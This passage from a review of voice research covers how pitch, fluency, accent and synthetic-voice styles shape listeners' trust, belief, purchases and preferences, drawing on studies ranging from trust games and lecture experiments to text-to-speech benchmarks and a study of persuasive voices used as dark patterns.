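In a second study, Goupil and colleagues applied the patterns to the invented words and played them to two new groups of 20 French listeners, who rated the clips one at a time on a seven-point scale. They told one group that the speakers had been answering questions of varying difficulty and asked how certain each speaker was. They told the other that the speakers had been playing a poker game that involved bluffing and asked whether each was lying.

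In the certainty group, 17 listeners rated the certain and honest patterns as more certain than the doubtful and lying ones, and nobody did the reverse. The patterns derived from judgments of honesty therefore also affected how certain a speaker sounded. In the poker group, eight listeners thought that the doubtful and lying patterns came from liars, seven thought that the confident-sounding ones did, and five showed no clear preference.

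The seven suspicious listeners are hard to explain by ease alone, since the sounds were the same whatever the researchers said about the speakers. Their suspicion makes sense if listeners ask why someone sounds confident, as people who expect a bluff may well do. The groups were small and answered different questions, so the poker story may not be the only cause of the split. Still, this is the clearest evidence here for the inference account.

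Listeners need not make this inference deliberately. When the researchers asked people how speakers sound when they are certain or lying, the answers had little in common. Most people said that speakers sound lower and louder when certain and higher when lying, but average pitch had not affected listeners' choices. Whether pitch rose or fell had affected those choices, but people did not agree on which direction to expect.

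The same 40 people had taken a memory test before they knew that the research concerned tone of voice. They heard six invented words, then picked the one they had heard from three written words. They recognised words in a doubtful or lying pattern slightly better than words in a confident one (a sensitivity score of 1.80 compared with 1.68, where 0 means guessing), and they answered about 50 milliseconds faster. If doubtful speech seemed unreliable because it was hard to take in, one might expect people to recognise those words less well and more slowly. But people sometimes attend more closely to difficult material. Researchers disagree about whether difficulty prompts more careful thinking, according to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of how people judge their own learning.

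### Other languages and longer speech

Goupil and colleagues repeated the certainty task with 22 English speakers and 21 Spanish speakers with no exposure to French. Both groups rated the patterns much as the French listeners had. The pattern strongly affected the ratings (F(3, 180) = 135.5), and this effect did not differ reliably between language groups (F(6, 180) = 1.4, p > .2). Another 12 people with various first languages, including Japanese, Mandarin and Marathi, gave similar ratings, and those who understood more French did not rate differently.

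This suggests that listeners don't need to learn a French convention to hear doubt in a French voice. It is weaker evidence that the pattern is universal, because the main comparison covered only three European languages. In tonal languages, pitch also distinguishes words, so speakers have less freedom to use it for other purposes. Ji, Hu and Jiang (2022), in *Segmental and suprasegmental encoding of speaker confidence in Wuxi dialect vowels*, recorded four speakers of a tonal dialect from eastern China speaking confidently, unconfidently and neutrally. Unconfident words were higher and more varied in pitch than neutral ones, and confident words were louder, which fits Goupil's pattern fairly well. But the speakers lengthened their words in both confident and unconfident speech, which doesn't fit the link between speed and certainty. The speakers were asked to sound confident or unsure, and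 the study did not test how listeners of the dialect would judge them.

Goupil's finding about varied pitch also seems to conflict with Brown's. Goupil's listeners heard varied pitch as a sign of doubt or lying, while Brown's rated flatter voices as less competent. The most likely reason is that Goupil and colleagues added random wobbles to half-second words, whereas Brown and colleagues stretched or compressed the natural melody of longer speech. A listener may hear a wobble as strain and a wide, well-shaped melody as engagement. The type of utterance also matters. In the experiments on greetings, listeners trusted a "hello" that ended high, but a high ending on "177 degrees" could sound like a question. A developer who turns up the pitch variation of a synthetic voice could make it sound either more competent or less certain and honest.

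### The same lecture in two voices

Studies of teaching, unlike ratings of trust, let researchers test what the listener learned. In an experiment published in 2013, Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney filmed an instructor explaining a scientific concept twice, using the same script, for about a minute each time. In one video she faced the camera and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other she hunched over a desk, read from notes and stumbled over words. Students gave the fluent version an average rating of 4.2 out of 5 and the disfluent version 1.5. Those who saw the fluent version expected to remember about twice as much as they later did, while the others predicted their scores fairly accurately. The two groups did not differ reliably in how much they remembered.

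Students in that experiment could have been reacting to her posture. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students’ Perceptions of Instructors*, isolated the voice. They used a 22-minute animated lecture on signal detection theory, a method for separating real detections from false alarms. The slides, timing and information were identical, and students heard the instructor but never saw her. One recording was calm and confident. In the other she said "um" often, paused awkwardly and sometimes trailed off. After the lecture, students predicted their score on a 20-question test, rated the instructor and took the test. In the table, the fluent version comes first in each pair:

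| When students took the test | Rating of instructor's knowledge (1–5) | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight away (70 students) | 4.69 and 4.15 | 62% and 62% | 66% and 65% |
| After 10 minutes (102 students) | 4.53 and 4.00 | 44% and 48% | 56% and 62% |
| After a day (91 students) | 4.70 and 4.34 | 63% and 57% | 60% and 52% |

The fluent instructor seemed more knowledgeable in all three experiments, although she was the same person giving the same information. The differences in how well prepared, organised and effective she seemed were even larger. Predicted scores did not differ reliably in any experiment. Actual scores differed reliably only after a day, when students who had heard the fluent version scored 8 points higher (p = .041).

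The voice changed students' opinion of the speaker much more than their estimate of what they had learned. This favours the inference account, since a lecture that was easier to take in should also have made students more confident about the test. Carpenter and colleagues also suggest that such effects probably reflect a belief that competent instructors speak more smoothly. However, they did not measure how easy students found the lecture to take in, and the slides may have given students a better basis for their predictions than the voice did.

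In the third experiment, 33 students did strongly agree that they had based their predictions on how well the instructor explained the material. Among these, the 12 who had heard the fluent version predicted much higher scores than they achieved, but the 21 who had heard the disfluent version did not (interaction p = .046). The result matches the 2013 experiment, but it comes from a small group of students selected by their own answers, so it needs replication.

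A study using a longer lecture also found a gap between felt and actual learning. Students watched one of two 31-minute videos of the same instructor. In one he moved about, gestured and varied his voice, while in the other he read from notes in a monotone. Students who saw the lively version thought they had learned more, but the two groups' memory test scores didn't differ, either straight away or a day later. Both groups scored well above people who had taken the test without watching a video, so the test could detect learning. Since the instructor's movements changed along with his voice, the result doesn't show how much of the illusion came from what students heard.

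Carpenter and colleagues also review older studies of expressive lecturers, who used gestures, humour and personal stories. Students generally rated these lecturers higher. Three studies found no reliable gain in test scores, while three others found that students learned more, in some cases by about 10%. Nobody has identified why the results differ. In 1973, researchers hired an actor to give medical educators an hour-long lecture on game theory filled with contradictions, vague references and irrelevant jokes. Over 90% of the audience found the talk interesting and well organised, and none later said they had suspected a hoax. The study had no comparison group and did not test what the audience had learned.

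### Accents as a test of ease

An unfamiliar accent can make speech harder to follow, but it is not evidence of whether the speaker has the facts right, so accents should help to distinguish the inference account from the ease account. In a 2010 study by Lev-Ari and Keysar, listeners rated trivia statements as less true when they heard them in a foreign accent, even though they knew the speakers were only reading prepared sentences. Under the inference account, a messenger's delivery should not affect belief in the message, so the finding was good evidence for the ease account. However, attempts to replicate it have had mixed results, so it is unclear how strong this evidence is.

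In *Voicing Uncertainty*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) had synthetic voices read weather forecasts to people deciding whether to salt icy roads. In an exploratory comparison, participants trusted the forecasts less in Indian and Kenyan accents than in British and American ones. Participants in the main experiment lived in the United States, where a British accent is also foreign, so a simple dislike of unfamiliar speech doesn't explain the result well. The Indian and Kenyan voices may have been harder to understand, or people may have applied stereotypes about the speakers. Stokes and colleagues cite earlier findings that listeners rate speakers of African American English as less credible than speakers of General American English, and speakers with the prestigious British accent as more intelligent than speakers of other dialects. Prejudice could explain those findings even if all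 the speakers were equally easy to understand.

Listeners may trust an accented voice less because it is harder to understand or because of how they feel about the speaker's group. A study could separate these causes by measuring how much of each clip listeners understood and their attitude toward that group, then checking whether belief fell only for clips that were hard to follow.

### When confident delivery does track knowledge

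Listeners are sometimes right to trust a confident voice. Goupil and colleagues cite research in which speakers' delivery varied with their certainty and competence even when nobody was listening. So when someone answers an unexpected question, a quick reply with a falling pitch is some evidence that they know the answer.

Fluency and confidence are weaker evidence of competence and honesty when the speaker has practised, has a reason to bluff, or is sure of something false. In the lecture experiments, for example, the instructor used a script both times, so her hesitations were not evidence of how much she knew. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that in a real course, an instructor who speaks smoothly may also have prepared better material. But when studies have compared students' ratings of their instructors with independent tests of what they learned, some have found a positive relationship,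 some none and some a negative one.

A developer can pair any synthetic voice with any answer, so the delivery reflects how likely the answer is to be right only if someone designs it to. Stokes and colleagues did something close to this in their weather forecasts by slowing hedging words such as "could potentially" to 65% of normal speed and lowering the pitch of those words by 5%. The delivery then matches the uncertainty in the wording, but the wording still has to match the chance that the forecast is right.

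## Does a voice change what listeners choose or believe when the words stay the same?

A rating has no consequences for the listener, who can call a smiling voice trustworthy and still look up the oven temperature before baking. To test whether a voice changes what people do, researchers ask listeners to make a decision, such as how much money to hand over, which product to pick or whether to accept a claim.

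### Trust measured in money

In the investment game, also known as the trust game, a player starts each round with some money and decides how much to give a partner. The experimenter multiplies that amount, often by three, and the partner decides how much to send back. For example, if a player has 10 coins and invests 6, the player keeps 4 and the partner receives 18. The player then ends the round with 13 coins if the partner returns 9, or 4 if the partner returns nothing. The investment shows how fairly the player expects the partner to behave, and repeated rounds show how experience changes that expectation. In voice studies, a computer program usually makes the partner's decisions and a recording supplies the voice.

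Knight, Lavan and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours*, tested whether the sound of a partner's voice matters in a game when the words reveal nothing about the partner's intentions. They recorded 12 men with a standard southern English accent saying short phrases such as "Get ready, it's me", once cheerfully and once neutrally, and chose one man for the game. New listeners, who each heard only one version, rated his cheerful voice 5.29 out of 7 for trustworthiness and his neutral voice 4.17. The cheerful version was also about 5.5 semitones higher.

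Eighty people then played 20 rounds each, hearing the same version throughout. They had 10 units per round and had to invest at least 1. Half had a generous partner that returned between 120% and 240% of each investment, so investing everything always paid. The other half had a mean partner that returned between nothing and 120%, or 60% on average, so the best policy was to invest the minimum. The average investments were:

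| Partner's behaviour | Cheerful voice | Neutral voice |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 7.68 | 7.61 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 4.46 |

Players invested about 3.4 units more in generous partners than in mean ones, but the voice made no reliable difference. Knight and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 0.096, which means the data were about ten times more probable under a model that ignored the voice than under one that included it.

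Even so, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A rough calculation from the reported means and standard deviations suggests that the cheerful voice could have changed average investments by anything from a loss of 1.4 units to a gain of 1.0. The results are less clear for the first round, when players had no experience of the partner. They invested 6.15 units with the cheerful voice and 5.70 with the neutral one. The difference was not reliable (p = .37), but the Bayes factor was inconclusive, and an experiment with 40 players per voice would usually miss a difference that small.

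### Smiling voices that kept their advantage

Torre, Goslin and White (2020), in *If your device could smile*, found the opposite with the same kind of game. Players trusted a virtual agent more when it had a smiling voice, and the advantage lasted even after the agent proved untrustworthy. Torre also co-authored Knight's study, so the conflicting results do not come from rival groups.

Knight and colleagues suggest that the words may explain the difference. The partners in Torre's games spoke longer sentences about the deal, such as "You have to trust me", so players could feel reassured or deceived. Torre's games also used several speakers and accents, which may have brought in listeners' beliefs about social groups. If Knight and colleagues are right about the words, their result may not apply well to voice assistants, because an assistant's reply usually makes a claim. A pleasant voice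 may make a claim more believable even if it has no effect when the words are "Get ready, it's me".

Torre's findings differ on what happens when a pleasant-sounding partner behaves badly. *The impact of voice on trust attributions* (Torre, 2017), a doctoral thesis with five investment-game experiments, describes a "congruency effect", in which players rewarded trustworthy-sounding partners who behaved well but punished them when they did not. In other experiments, a smile softened reactions to bad behaviour. *The Effect of Audio-Visual Smiles on Social Influence* (Torre, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) points out that the smile in those experiments came before the player's decision. A smile at that point may leave the player hoping that the partner will cooperate next time, whereas a smile just after a betrayal could make things worse. Nobody has tested this explanation directly in a voice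 game. Knight's players invested slightly less in a mean partner with the cheerful voice, but the difference was too small to support either view.

In trust games, players do not always give more money to the voices that listeners rate as more trustworthy or competent. In rating studies, listeners tended to trust a recording more when researchers lowered its pitch. But in O'Connor's trust games, 118 students heard 48 voices with slightly raised or lowered pitch and favoured the higher-pitched ones whether the risk was low or high, according to the news site PsyPost. Listeners also tend to rate slowed voices as less competent, but Torre, White and colleagues (2023), in *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust*, found that players put more trust in partners who spoke relatively slowly. A plausible reason is that investors care more about whether a partner is kind than clever,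 which would make competence ratings a poor guide to who receives the money. Consistent with this, Brown and colleagues' listeners heard speeded voices as less benevolent, and raising the pitch of women's voices made them sound warmer.

The effect of a voice may also depend on whether listeners can compare it with others. O'Connor's students could compare one voice with the next, but Knight's players heard only one version. People who rate spoken replies in pairs can also compare, so differences in delivery may matter more to them than to someone who uses one assistant every day.

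### An authoritative voice and a low starting point

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, studied whether companies could use synthetic voices as a dark pattern, a design that steers users towards choices that serve the company. They used female Mandarin voices from a commercial speech engine. One was neutral, like an ordinary assistant's. The other five, which they called authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain, each had a normal and an exaggerated version.

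In the main study, 36 people used a website to do shopping and question-answering tasks. The shopping tasks covered choosing a product, deciding whether to buy, and considering a return or a bad review. The question-answering tasks covered political, environmental and medical claims that the researchers had confirmed were false. When a task offered a choice between options, Zhang and colleagues counted how often people chose the one the researchers wanted them to choose.

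The authoritative voice had a large effect in both settings. In question answering, the normal version raised selection of the target from 22.7% to 77.3%, and exaggerating the voice added nothing (76.4%). In shopping, the normal version raised selection from 2.9% to 35.3%, and the exaggerated version raised it to 61.7%. The paper's headline figure of +2027.6% comes from the last of these changes:

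| Setting | Neutral voice | Authoritative voice, highest figure | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 22.7% | 77.3% | 54.6 | +240.5% |
| Shopping | 2.9% | 61.7% | 58.8 | +2027.6% |

The two effects are almost the same size in percentage points. The relative change is over eight times larger in shopping because hardly anyone chose the target when the neutral voice presented it, so the increase is divided by a number close to zero. The shopping percentages match 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34, to within rounding. If one more person had chosen the target in the neutral voice, the baseline would have been 5.9% and the headline increase would have fallen to about 950%, even though the authoritative voice would have been just as persuasive.

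A rise of over 50 points is still very large, but several features of the study make it hard to say how much would carry over to other settings:

- The participants averaged 22.6 years of age and all knew voice assistants. The researchers recruited them by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know, so the group was probably more alike than the general public.
- Everyone heard female voices in Mandarin, so the results may differ for male voices or other languages. The researchers themselves expect authority to work better in a male voice.
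- Zhang and colleagues adjusted the text as well as the voice to keep the two consistent. They describe the changes as minimal, but the words did not always stay the same, so the voice may not deserve all the credit.
- The neutral voice produced different starting points in question answering, from 22.7% in the authoritative comparison to 34.8% in the friendly one. Differences between items or chance may therefore account for some of the change.

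The "authoritative" voice also combined several changes. The normal version was less than a semitone lower than the neutral voice, but it was slower and much rougher, with a harmonic-to-noise ratio of 11.7 decibels compared with 16.9 for the neutral voice. The normal friendly voice was lower still, although the researchers had intended friendly voices to be higher. A developer could not copy the effect by lowering the pitch alone.

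### Friendly voices sold products but weakened claims

The tasks that used seven-point scales show more clearly that the same voice can help in one setting and hurt in another. In shopping, participants rated their intention to buy. In question answering, they rated their trust in a claim. The table gives the neutral score followed by the score with each voice:

| Voice | Intention to buy | Trust in a claim |
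|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 3.12 to 3.76 | 4.97 to 5.20 |
| Friendly | 2.88 to 3.23 | 4.91 to 4.42 |
| Urgent | 3.50 to 3.74, then 3.24 when exaggerated | 4.78 to 3.85 |

The friendly voice made people a little more eager to buy but less inclined to believe what they heard. A third pair of tasks gave a similar result. The friendly voice raised trust from 3.29 to 3.85 when the assistant tried to discourage returns and bad reviews, but lowered it from 4.27 to 3.73 when participants judged the credibility of information. The emotional voice also raised trust in the first of these tasks and lowered it in the second.

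Participants' comments help to explain the result. One said that overly friendly voices resembled sales pitches. Another found the friendly voice too casual and wondered whether the speaker was taking the topic seriously. A third liked a friendly, calm voice, but said that when someone exaggerated it, "it just feels fake". These comments came from interviews after the tasks, and people can be wrong about why they chose something, but the ratings moved in the direction the comments suggest. Because the claims were false, listeners were better off for the doubt the friendly voice caused.

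Stated trust and choice did not always match, however. In the question-answering task that required a choice, the friendly voice raised selection of the false target from 34.8% to 55.9%. An unusual voice may draw attention to an option without making it more credible, but attention cannot explain the whole effect, because the authoritative and emotional voices each raised selection by about 55 points, compared with 21 points for the friendly voice.

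Men tended to favour friendly and young female voices, while women tended to prefer authoritative ones. This pattern held for 25 of the 36 participants. The sample had 22 women and 14 men, so a group with more men might have shown a smaller advantage for authoritative voices.

### Assistants that recommend products

In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* (Pias, Huang and colleagues, 2024), 335 people imagined using a voice assistant to check product reviews. Each person heard one type of synthetic voice read reviews of six household products. After each review, they rated how likely they were to buy the product, and at the end they rated how compelling and convincing the voice was.

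Pias and colleagues report that positive and neutral tones were more persuasive than negative ones, with a large effect for positive tones and a medium one for neutral tones. But only positive reviews came in a positive tone, and only negative reviews came in a negative tone, so the large effect compares different words as well as different tones. The fair comparisons are between the neutral tone and the emotional one for the same kind of review. For positive reviews, the two tones were about equally persuasive. For negative reviews, the neutral tone was more persuasive than the negative one, and people became less likely to buy the product.

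The effects of age and gender were small. Listeners found a middle-aged woman's voice less persuasive than a middle-aged man's (d = 0.40) or a younger woman's (d = 0.38), where d is the difference in standard deviations. Both reliable differences involve middle-aged women's voices, so the evidence fits a penalty for those voices at least as well as it fits the researchers' interpretation, an advantage for middle-aged men and younger women.

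The combination of the voice's age and gender affected purchase decisions only indirectly, through the persuasiveness rating. Even this effect is open to question because people rated the voice after saying whether they would buy the products, so those who already liked the products may have found the voice more convincing for that reason. The purchases were also imaginary, so nobody had to spend money.

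*Building Trust Through Voice* (Pias, Freel and colleagues, 2024) reports a second analysis of the same 335 people, this time on trust. Participants found a voice more attractive when its tone was positive or neutral rather than negative, and they trusted an assistant more when they found its voice attractive. Positive and neutral tones did not differ here either, and the voice's age and gender had no significant effect on trust. Some participants liked a neutral voice because it sounded unbiased. In the first paper, one participant called an enthusiastic voice suspicious because it seemed to be selling something, much as Zhang's participants complained about friendly voices.

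Dubiel and colleagues have studied a related question, but neither of their findings provides a figure to compare with these. In 2020 they reported that listeners considered a synthetic voice more truthful in a debating style than in a storytelling one, according to Pias and colleagues. In 2024, Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva suggested that the fidelity of a voice, roughly how closely it resembles natural speech, could act as a dark pattern. Zhang and colleagues described their Mandarin study as extending that work to a wider range of vocal styles.

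### When listeners can judge the speaker by results

The voice matters less when people can see how well the speaker performs. In *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues gave 20 teams, 69 people in all, 40 minutes to solve a puzzle over a video call. An audio-only assistant gave every team six clues at fixed times. The clues were true for half the teams and false for the other half. The assistant had either a human actor's voice or a robotic synthetic one, and each clue had the same wording in both voices.

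Participants then rated six statements about the assistant's clues and competence from 1 to 5, giving a trust score between 6 and 30. True clues raised this score by 15.6 points. The human voice raised it by 1.9, with a standard error of 2.3, so that difference could easily be due to chance. After 30 minutes, teams with true clues had reached 1.4 more of the puzzle's seven milestones, while the voice made almost no difference (−0.2, standard error 0.52). By the end, the advantage of true clues was no longer reliable. Several teams with false clues had realised the assistant was unhelpful and then made rapid progress.

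This design had only five teams for each combination of voice and clues, so it could have missed a difference of about one milestone between the voices. It also compared a human voice with a robotic one, not a warm voice with a flat one. Still, the result fits Knight's, because in both experiments the assistant's or partner's behaviour mattered far more than its voice. The smiling voice in Torre, Goslin and White's game is the main exception, since players kept trusting it after the agent had let them down.

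Voice had its largest effect in the Mandarin study, where people chose between claims and products without feedback that could correct a first impression. Authoritative and emotional voices steered people towards a false claim about equally well. On the rating scales, emotional and friendly voices helped more with selling, and a friendly voice could make a factual claim less believable. In the product-review study, a cheerful voice was not reliably better than a calm one.

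People who rate pairs of spoken replies are usually more like Zhang's participants than Westby's teams, because they judge an answer without seeing the result of acting on it. In the oven example, the listeners vote before the cake is ready.

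## Which delivery wins when two voices speak the same reply?

When two clips contain the same words, a listener who prefers one must be responding to the delivery or the sound quality. If both oven replies gave the correct 177 degrees, one in the level voice and the other in the smiling one, either could win. Listeners complain most about flat speech, but they also dislike emotion that doesn't suit the words, and they disagree a good deal about which voices are pleasant.

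### The same turn on a simulated phone call

For their customer-service study, Girard and colleagues took the text of 120 agent turns from a collection of role-played calls in eight fields, including banking, airlines and roadside assistance. The turns were 8 to 30 words long and came from 97 actors, and the researchers checked each transcript by hand. The six TTS systems received only the text, with no information about the call or instructions about tone.

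Each system supplied eight stock voices, half of them female. The researchers randomly assigned each actor one voice from each system, matching the actor's sex where they knew it. They passed all the clips through a simulated telephone line and set them to the same speech level, so that listeners would have less reason to choose a clip for being louder or crisper.

In each trial, listeners heard the customer's previous turn and then two agents speaking the same reply. Half of the listeners judged human-likeness and half judged conversational preference. In the first experiment, 455 listeners made 13,649 choices between TTS systems. In the second, another 199 listeners made 5,868 choices between a system and the actor's recording. The researchers played every pair in both orders and never told listeners whether an agent was human.

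Four systems show how much the question mattered. The table gives the chance that listeners would choose each system over an average one, with a p value for the change that allows for the number of tests:

| System | More like a real person | Prefer to talk to | Adjusted p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% | .004 |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% | .020 |
| Google | 33% | 49% | .007 |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% | .128 |

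Cartesia's system came first on preference and nearly tied with Rime's on human-likeness, while OpenAI's came last on both. Girard and colleagues tested and rejected the explanation that listeners had simply answered one question more carelessly than the other (χ²(4) = 25.6, p < .001). That would have moved all the systems' scores closer to 50% without changing their order.

Averaged across the six systems, the synthetic voices beat the actors 19% of the time on human-likeness and 36% of the time on preference. Every system lost clearly on human-likeness. On preference, Cartesia's system won 49% of the time (95% confidence interval 42% to 57%), so listeners were about as willing to talk to it as to a trained actor. Girard and colleagues give a plausible reason why human-likeness and preference can differ. Customers may not want to talk to a bored or curt agent, even though it may sound more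 human than an enthusiastic one.

### Pace, pauses and pitch

The researchers also measured seven features of delivery and tested whether the difference between two clips on each feature predicted which clip listeners chose. They put all seven in one model, so the estimate for speaking rate, for example, holds the other six constant.

On both the preference and human-likeness questions, listeners tended to choose the clip with faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses. On the preference question, they also favoured clips with more pitch variation and a sharper fall in pitch on the last word. Pitch variation was the only feature whose effect differed reliably between the questions. The odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation advantage in pitch variation was 1.25 times as large for preference as for human-likeness (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.41).

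The preference for falling pitch fits Goupil and colleagues' finding that falling pitch sounds more certain. The preference for varied pitch is closer to the results of Brown and colleagues, who altered the natural melody of longer speech, than to Goupil's results for random pitch changes in single words.

These findings are correlations. The study did not vary a clip's speed while keeping everything else the same, so faster clips may have won for another reason. The analysis controlled for differences between systems and between voices, but not for unmeasured qualities such as a pleasant timbre. The model also gives each feature a single slope, which treats every increase in speed as equally helpful, so the study cannot show at what point speech becomes too fast.

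The results support a modest preference for livelier melody in an agent people would talk to. They don't show whether a friendlier tone helps, because none of the seven features measures warmth.

Girard and colleagues tried three programs that developers might use to predict ratings instead of asking listeners. The programs, UTMOS, UTMOSv2 and NISQA, were all trained on people's judgments of naturalness. None reliably predicted preference, and clips with higher UTMOS or UTMOSv2 scores were less likely to win on human-likeness. All three programs scored the actors below every synthetic system, although listeners found the actors the most human.

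### One system, several voices

In the customer-service study, the standard deviation among voices within a TTS system was 0.82 times that among systems on human-likeness and 0.73 times on preference. The choice of voice therefore accounts for about 40% of the combined variance from voices and systems on human-likeness, and 35% on preference. The ratios are uncertain, with confidence intervals of 0.56 to 1.04 and 0.49 to 0.93.

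The systems also differed in how much their voices varied in human-likeness. Google's eight voices scored almost the same, with a standard deviation below 0.01 on the Bradley–Terry scale, while Deepgram's had a standard deviation of 0.84. A Deepgram voice one standard deviation above the system's average would beat an average Deepgram voice about 70% of the time. A test with one voice per system could therefore put Deepgram near the top or the bottom depending on which voice the researchers picked. Studies of warmth that compare a single warm voice with a single flat one have the same problem, since listeners may be responding to the voices themselves rather than to how warmly they speak.

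### What drove choices in ten Indian languages

Anand and colleagues used far more material and asked listeners why they chose as they did. Seven TTS systems read 5,357 sentences, most of which mixed in English words, as everyday speech in India often does. The systems used their recommended default voices, and the researchers paired only voices of the same gender. Over 1,900 native speakers compared the clips after passing two screening tasks, one of which was to tell a clean recording from a degraded one.

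Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS won 70% of its comparisons and came first in nine of the ten languages, nearly tying with ElevenLabs' system in Marathi. The open-source system IndicF5 won 19%. The systems ranked second to fourth were about as easy to understand as the leader and made few errors, but raters found them less expressive and less lively.

The researchers used SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs, to see how their classifier predicted overall choices from the six narrower judgments. Expressiveness and intelligibility received the most credit, followed by liveliness and voice quality. Background noise and "hallucinations" (skipped words or unintended sounds) received the least. The classifier was 84% to 91% accurate on languages that were not in its training data, which suggests that raters in different languages combined the qualities in similar ways.

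Listeners in this study favored expressive delivery, which Anand and colleagues defined by how appropriate the prosody, intonation and emotion were to the sentence. A calm reading of a bank balance could therefore score higher for expressiveness than an excited one. Energy and pace were covered by a separate liveliness scale, from monotonous to engaging, and livelier delivery also helped, though to a smaller extent.

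Most of the systems did well on noise and hallucinations, so those qualities rarely separated two clips. Their low weight therefore doesn't mean that listeners ignore them. If one system had often dropped words, accuracy would probably have decided many more votes.

### Emotional stories and the people who told them

VOICE-H, a benchmark from the commercial research firm Askable Labs (2026), compares synthetic speech with recordings of the people who first said the words. From its collection of over 40,000 user interviews, the firm picked 100 passages in which people told stories of frustration or excitement. In the English study, 17 TTS models read the passages aloud, and 725 people compared these readings with each other and with the original recordings. The firm had 15,217 comparisons after removing unreliable raters.

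Raters judged each pair on naturalness, accuracy, and how well the emotion and tone matched the text. They then gave an overall preference, from strongly preferring one clip to strongly preferring the other, and explained it in writing. Emotion and tone predicted the overall preference best, with a weight of 46%, compared with 35% for naturalness and 19% for accuracy. The order of the questions may have contributed to this link, because these raters, unlike those in the Indian study, scored the details first and may have based their overall preference on them. The passages were also emotional by design, so tone probably matters less in a factual reply, such as one that gives an oven temperature.

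The written comments show what raters disliked about the emotion:

| Complaint about emotion | Negative mentions |
|---|---|
| Flat or monotone | 1,128 |
| Wrong emotion for the words | 500 |
| Too much emotion | 452 |

Flatness was the most common complaint, but nearly half of the complaints were about misplaced or overdone emotion. These totals depend on which models took part. Eleven v4, which had the highest overall score, lost 420 comparisons, and 34 of the comments on those losses called it dramatic or over the top, while six called it flat. Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, which scored almost the same, drew 13 comments of each kind in 466 losses. Askable Labs counted the comments by keyword, so the figures are approximate, but they suggest that a model that no longer sounds dull can start to lose votes for sounding theatrical.

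Raters also often liked an "um" that sounded natural and disliked one that sounded inserted. The pauses and fillers of Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 drew 55 positive mentions and 19 negative ones. Those of a weaker model, Lightning V3.1, drew 2 positive and 82 negative. Mentions of the human speakers' hesitations were split almost evenly, 101 to 98.

Surprisingly, the human recordings came ninth out of 18, and seven of the eight models above them won by more than the margin of error. This seems to contradict the customer-service study, in which most synthetic voices lost to the actors. Differences in the recordings explain at least some of the gap. Girard and colleagues used trained actors and gave every voice the same telephone sound. The people in VOICE-H were interviewed by an AI moderator and often described emotional events matter-of-factly, and some of their recordings were muffled or had background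 noise. When raters mentioned poor recording quality in a human clip, the clip lost 138 times out of 180. But raters mentioned it in only about 11% of human appearances, so bad audio explains the whole result only if many raters marked clips down for it without saying so.

The human speakers also had the third-lowest accuracy score, although the text was a transcript of what they had said. The firm had checked the transcripts by hand, so the words should have matched almost perfectly. Raters may have struggled with muffled speech or unfamiliar accents and marked the speakers down. If so, delivery changed the rating of something close to content, even though both clips had the same words.

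Some limits apply to the whole benchmark. Askable Labs published the results itself. The right-hand clip won 53.9% of decisive votes, and the scores do not correct for this bias. However, the firm put each model on a random side, which should spread the advantage fairly evenly. The top four models scored too close together to name a winner.

### A helper and a storyteller

The job a voice is doing can change which delivery people want. Tuttösí, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *EmojiVoice*, compared three synthetic voices for a robot. One was fairly flat. Another was steadily pleasant, like the cheerful voices that many robots have. The third changed its emotional style from phrase to phrase, following emojis in the script. The same 24 people first watched the robot help someone in a scripted conversation and later heard it tell a short fairy tale. They rated each voice out of 10:

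| Task and rating | Flat | Pleasant | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper: expressiveness | 1.71 | 5.71 | 7.42 |
| Helper: suitability | 4.54 | 6.96 | 5.25 |
| Story: expressiveness | 2.95 | 4.04 | 7.75 |
| Story: suitability | 4.17 | 5.29 | 6.08 |

The varied voice was the most expressive in both tasks, but people preferred the pleasant voice for the helper and the varied voice for the story. Some said the varied voice made the helper sound sassy, as if the robot were judging them. In the story, one person found the pleasant voice interesting at first and then boring. The flat voice sounded depressed as a helper but neutral as a storyteller.

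The reversal would be strong evidence that the task decides which delivery wins if the researchers had varied the order of the voices. In each task, all participants heard the voices in the same order, and the winning voice came last both times. Broukhim and colleagues found that listeners tended to rate the later of two replies higher, so the order may explain part of the reversal. A language model also wrote the helper's script to include every emoji, among them anger and eye-rolling, which may have made the varied voice seem ruder than a sensible expressive helper would. Judging by the listeners' comments, the task is still likely part of the explanation, and Woszczyk and colleagues likewise found that the most human-sounding voices were less convincing as AI assistants.

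### Personal taste

Three people in each *EmojiVoice* task preferred the flat voice, and they said that a robot should sound like one. Researchers can measure how much of a preference is personal like this and how much listeners share, provided that people rate the same clips twice. A rating that a listener repeats reflects taste, while one that changes at random reflects inconsistency. One measure, the beholder index, is

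private share = V_private / (V_private + V_shared)

where V_shared is the variance in how much listeners as a group like different clips, and V_private is the variance in how individual listeners consistently depart from the group. An index of 0 means that everyone ranks the clips alike, and 1 means that the group has no common preference at all.

Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, studied recordings of 22 Brazilian singers. The singers read song lyrics aloud in Portuguese, once as if to an adult audience and once as if to a baby, and also sang them in three styles. In Frankfurt, 62 people rated how much they liked each clip from 1 to 9, in two sessions no more than two weeks apart. For speech directed at adults, personal taste accounted for about three-quarters of the stable differences in liking (a private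 share of 0.75). A single listener's ratings correlated at only 0.36 with the average of everyone else's.

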